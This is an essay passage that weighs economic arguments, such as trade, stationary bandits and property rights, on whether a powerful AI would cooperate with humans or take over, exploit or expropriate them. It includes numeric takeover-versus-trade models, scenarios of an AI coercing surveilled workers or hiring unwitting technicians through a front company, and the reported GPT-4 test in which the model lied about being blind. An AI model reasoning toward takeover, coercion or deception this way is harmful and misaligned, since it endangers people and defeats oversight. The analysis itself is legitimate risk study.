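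A court could enforce a contract to exchange computing time for a vaccine, but it couldn't enforce an AI's promise not to overthrow humanity, because a successful takeover would leave no court to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein therefore hope that a long series of small bargains would be worth more to the AI than a takeover.

In one model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, while attacking a side that is still trading gives the attacker 5,000 and ends all trade. Trading is worth more than attacking after 1,667 trades, provided neither side knows in advance which trade will be the last.

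This calculation leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just increase the number of trades required. But an impatient enough AI would never find trade more valuable. With a discount factor of 0.95 per trade, an endless series of trades is worth only 60. For trade to be more valuable, the factor has to be above 0.9994. An AI that traded every day could meet this condition with a yearly factor of just over 0.8, but one that traded once a year would need a yearly factor above 0.9994.

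### Bandits who stay

An AI too powerful for any court to restrain might still have a reason not to take everything at once. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) asked why people in 1920s China preferred a warlord who taxed them heavily and continually to bandits who robbed them and moved on.

A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, so his victims have little reason to produce much. A stationary bandit controls one territory and expects to be there next year. He takes only part of what his subjects produce so that they keep working, and he protects them from other thieves. Olson compares him to a rancher who waters and guards his cattle, not to a wolf.

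Like a rancher's care for cattle, the bandit's restraint has limits. Suppose his subjects would produce 100 units without taxes, and one unit less for each percentage point of tax. He collects the most at a rate of 50%, when they produce 50 units and he takes 25. At 25%, he would collect about 19 units and they would keep about 56. He chooses the higher rate, which gives him about 6 more units and leaves them with about 31 fewer.

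He will also pay for public services only to the extent that they increase his own income. At a tax rate of 50%, a clinic that costs one unit must raise output by at least two units to be worth building for him. He would probably never build a clinic for people too old to work.

A ruler's restraint also depends on how long he expects to rule. Olson explains that a ruler who cares only about the coming year gains by confiscating any property worth more than the tax he could collect on it that year. An AI agent with a month-long job would have even less reason to leave people anything.

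Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies Olson's argument to a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and has no rivals. It can take everything now, which brings in S, but people then lose their incentive to work and it gets only s in each later period. Or it can collect a moderate tax, T, in every period. With a discount factor of d, it prefers the tax if

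d(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, taxing is worth more than taking everything at any discount factor above two-thirds. At 0.95, the tax is worth 800 in total and taking everything is worth 290. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

But Olson's argument gives the AI reason to treat people well only while it can get more by taxing their work than by using the places where they live in some other way. If it could remove them and produce 50 per period there with its own machines, it would do better without them, and being patient would not give it a reason to keep them.

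Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats dictators much like profit-maximizers, which doesn't fit Stalin or Mao. An AI with a single goal might fit his theory better than they did, but it would then treat people well only as far as doing so served that goal.

### Paid, forced and deceived workers

Olson's subjects can choose to work less when taxes rise. An AI that could watch and punish each worker might not leave them that choice. Thompson argues that such an AI, if patient, would act as a "rational slave-owner", providing food, healthcare and education to the extent that these raised output. It would have a reason to avoid pointless cruelty, but no reason to free its workers or to feed people who would never be productive.

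Using force also takes resources. According to Olson, hunter-gatherers had little or no incentive to keep slaves because captives didn't produce enough beyond their own subsistence to justify guarding them.

Suppose a technician's willing work is worth 100 a day to an agent, and the wage is 60, leaving the agent 40. If the agent forces the technician to work, the technician is less careful and produces only 70, while food costs 20 and guarding costs 30. That leaves the agent 20, so it prefers to pay the wage. But if cameras and software cut the cost of guarding to 5, using force would leave the agent 45. Since AI could make surveillance much cheaper, the cost of guarding people may soon stop deterring agents from forcing them to work.

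Force works best when the results are easy to check. An overseer can count the servers a technician installs, but can't easily tell whether the technician has kept quiet about a strange noise in a cooling pump. Chip plants also rely on unwritten knowledge that workers could withhold. An agent that needs this kind of help has a better reason to keep its workers content.

An agent that needs people's cooperation may still not have to be honest with them. Salib and Goldstein recount a safety test in which GPT-4 had to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. When the worker asked why it needed help, GPT-4 pretended to be blind. An agent could likewise hire willing technicians through an ordinary-looking company without telling them what their work was for. The technicians might quit if they found out, but the agent may need them only until the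 job is done.

People might also protect themselves by producing less. Thompson models an AI that has one chance to rob people and no stake in their future. If people expect it to take any surplus, they produce only what they need to live. The AI can't steal goods that nobody has made, so if it wants more, it has to pay in advance, and a patient enough AI will. This allows trade without courts, but only if the AI can't force people to produce.

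### Do rivals usually leave each other alone?

Some people expect conflict between humans and AI to end in cooperation or avoidance because conflict in nature often does. Ethiopian wolves hunt rodents among grazing gelada monkeys and generally leave the young monkeys alone. Salib and Goldstein mention small fish that swim safely into predators' mouths to clean their teeth. Where two species have nothing to exchange, avoidance is often easier than fighting. For example, swimmers leave the water when jellyfish appear rather than trying to wipe them out.

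On this view, a more capable AI would find it easier to destroy people, but also easier to trade with them or get what it needed elsewhere. So greater ability alone would not make destruction more likely.

That is true, but it doesn't show that peace is likely. An AI would choose whichever course served its goal best, and the two sides can easily avoid each other only if neither wants what the other is using. People easily leave jellyfish alone because they don't want to farm the open sea, but they have been much less willing to leave forest animals alone when they wanted the land. A survey of living species also overstates how often rivals coexist, because it misses the species that their rivals drove to extinction.

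Human groups may be a better comparison. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. They also describe a randomized trial in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the idea that mutual gain reduces violence. But these groups were all human, and none could do without the others' work as easily as an advanced AI might do without ours.

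### Would AIs keep human property law?

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, makes an argument that would apply even if human labor became worthless and people lived off land, shares and other property. In *The case for AI property rights*, he proposes letting AIs own property too. He argues that they would then have a selfish reason to leave people's property alone, because any AI that helped rob people would have to worry about being robbed next.

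In AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi's main example is Alaska, which has about $1 trillion of wealth, not counting federal property. The other 49 states could change the law and take it all, and Alaska couldn't stop them. He thinks they refrain mostly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards, and the economy would collapse. He says industrial output fell by 80% when the Bolsheviks tried to abolish private property after the Russian Revolution. A civil war was going on at the same time, so the policy wasn't the only cause.

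The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that AIs could take property only from those who no longer produced anything, so every productive AI would still feel safe. Assadi replied that each AI could expect newer models to make it obsolete oneday, and would want to keep its savings when that happened. He also asked why people couldn't have upgrades too, if upgrades could keep AIs productive forever. Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade because engineers can examine them in far more detail than they can examine a human brain.

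Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that AIs could respect one another's property without respecting ours, just as people who respect one another's property don't consider a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs. They add that AIs might inspect one another's minds for signs of dishonesty, or jointly build another AI that they all trusted to represent them. In their view, people couldn't join such agreements because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

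Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people could keep owning most property in a world with much more capable AIs. They compare this to a city where, by law, mice own most of the property and make all the important decisions. Nobody could predict exactly how the humans would take control, but it would be surprising if they didn't.

Assadi's essay challenges some of these assumptions. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so AIs may be unable to verify one another's intentions, and one of them could hide a back door in an enforcer they build together. He also argues that weaker parties can be safe among much more sophisticated ones. Amazon, for example, doesn't seize the stock of a man selling ice cream on a beach, though it is far better organized than he is. But both are subject to a government that neither controls, and people might have no such protection from AIs.

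Historical evidence also supports Yudkowsky and Soares on one important point. Slaveholding societies protected free citizens' property rights for centuries while denying those rights to enslaved people, and the citizens did not conclude that they would lose their own rights next.

Robbing an excluded group can also hurt outsiders who do business with it. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the wealth of merchants from converted Jewish families. Foreigners who had lent them money couldn't recover it, and became reluctant to trade with Portuguese merchants. But the Inquisition used the money to pursue more victims, and the king and nobles could do little to stop it. AIs that had lent money to people would likewise have a reason to oppose seizing those people's wealth, but they might not be able to prevent it.

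Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI outgrows all the others, because that AI would need no property rules to deal with them. The argument also fails if AIs become so good at coordinating that they no longer need such rules. His worst historical case is the British colonization of Tasmania, where a powerful society suddenly met a much weaker one with which it shared no legal system. He therefore thinks people would be safer if many different AIs developed gradually within human companies and markets.

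Even if AIs kept human property law, it would protect people only as far as they owned something. A shareholder in a chip company might live very well without working, but someone with no savings, whose labor nobody wanted, could starve without any AI breaking the law.
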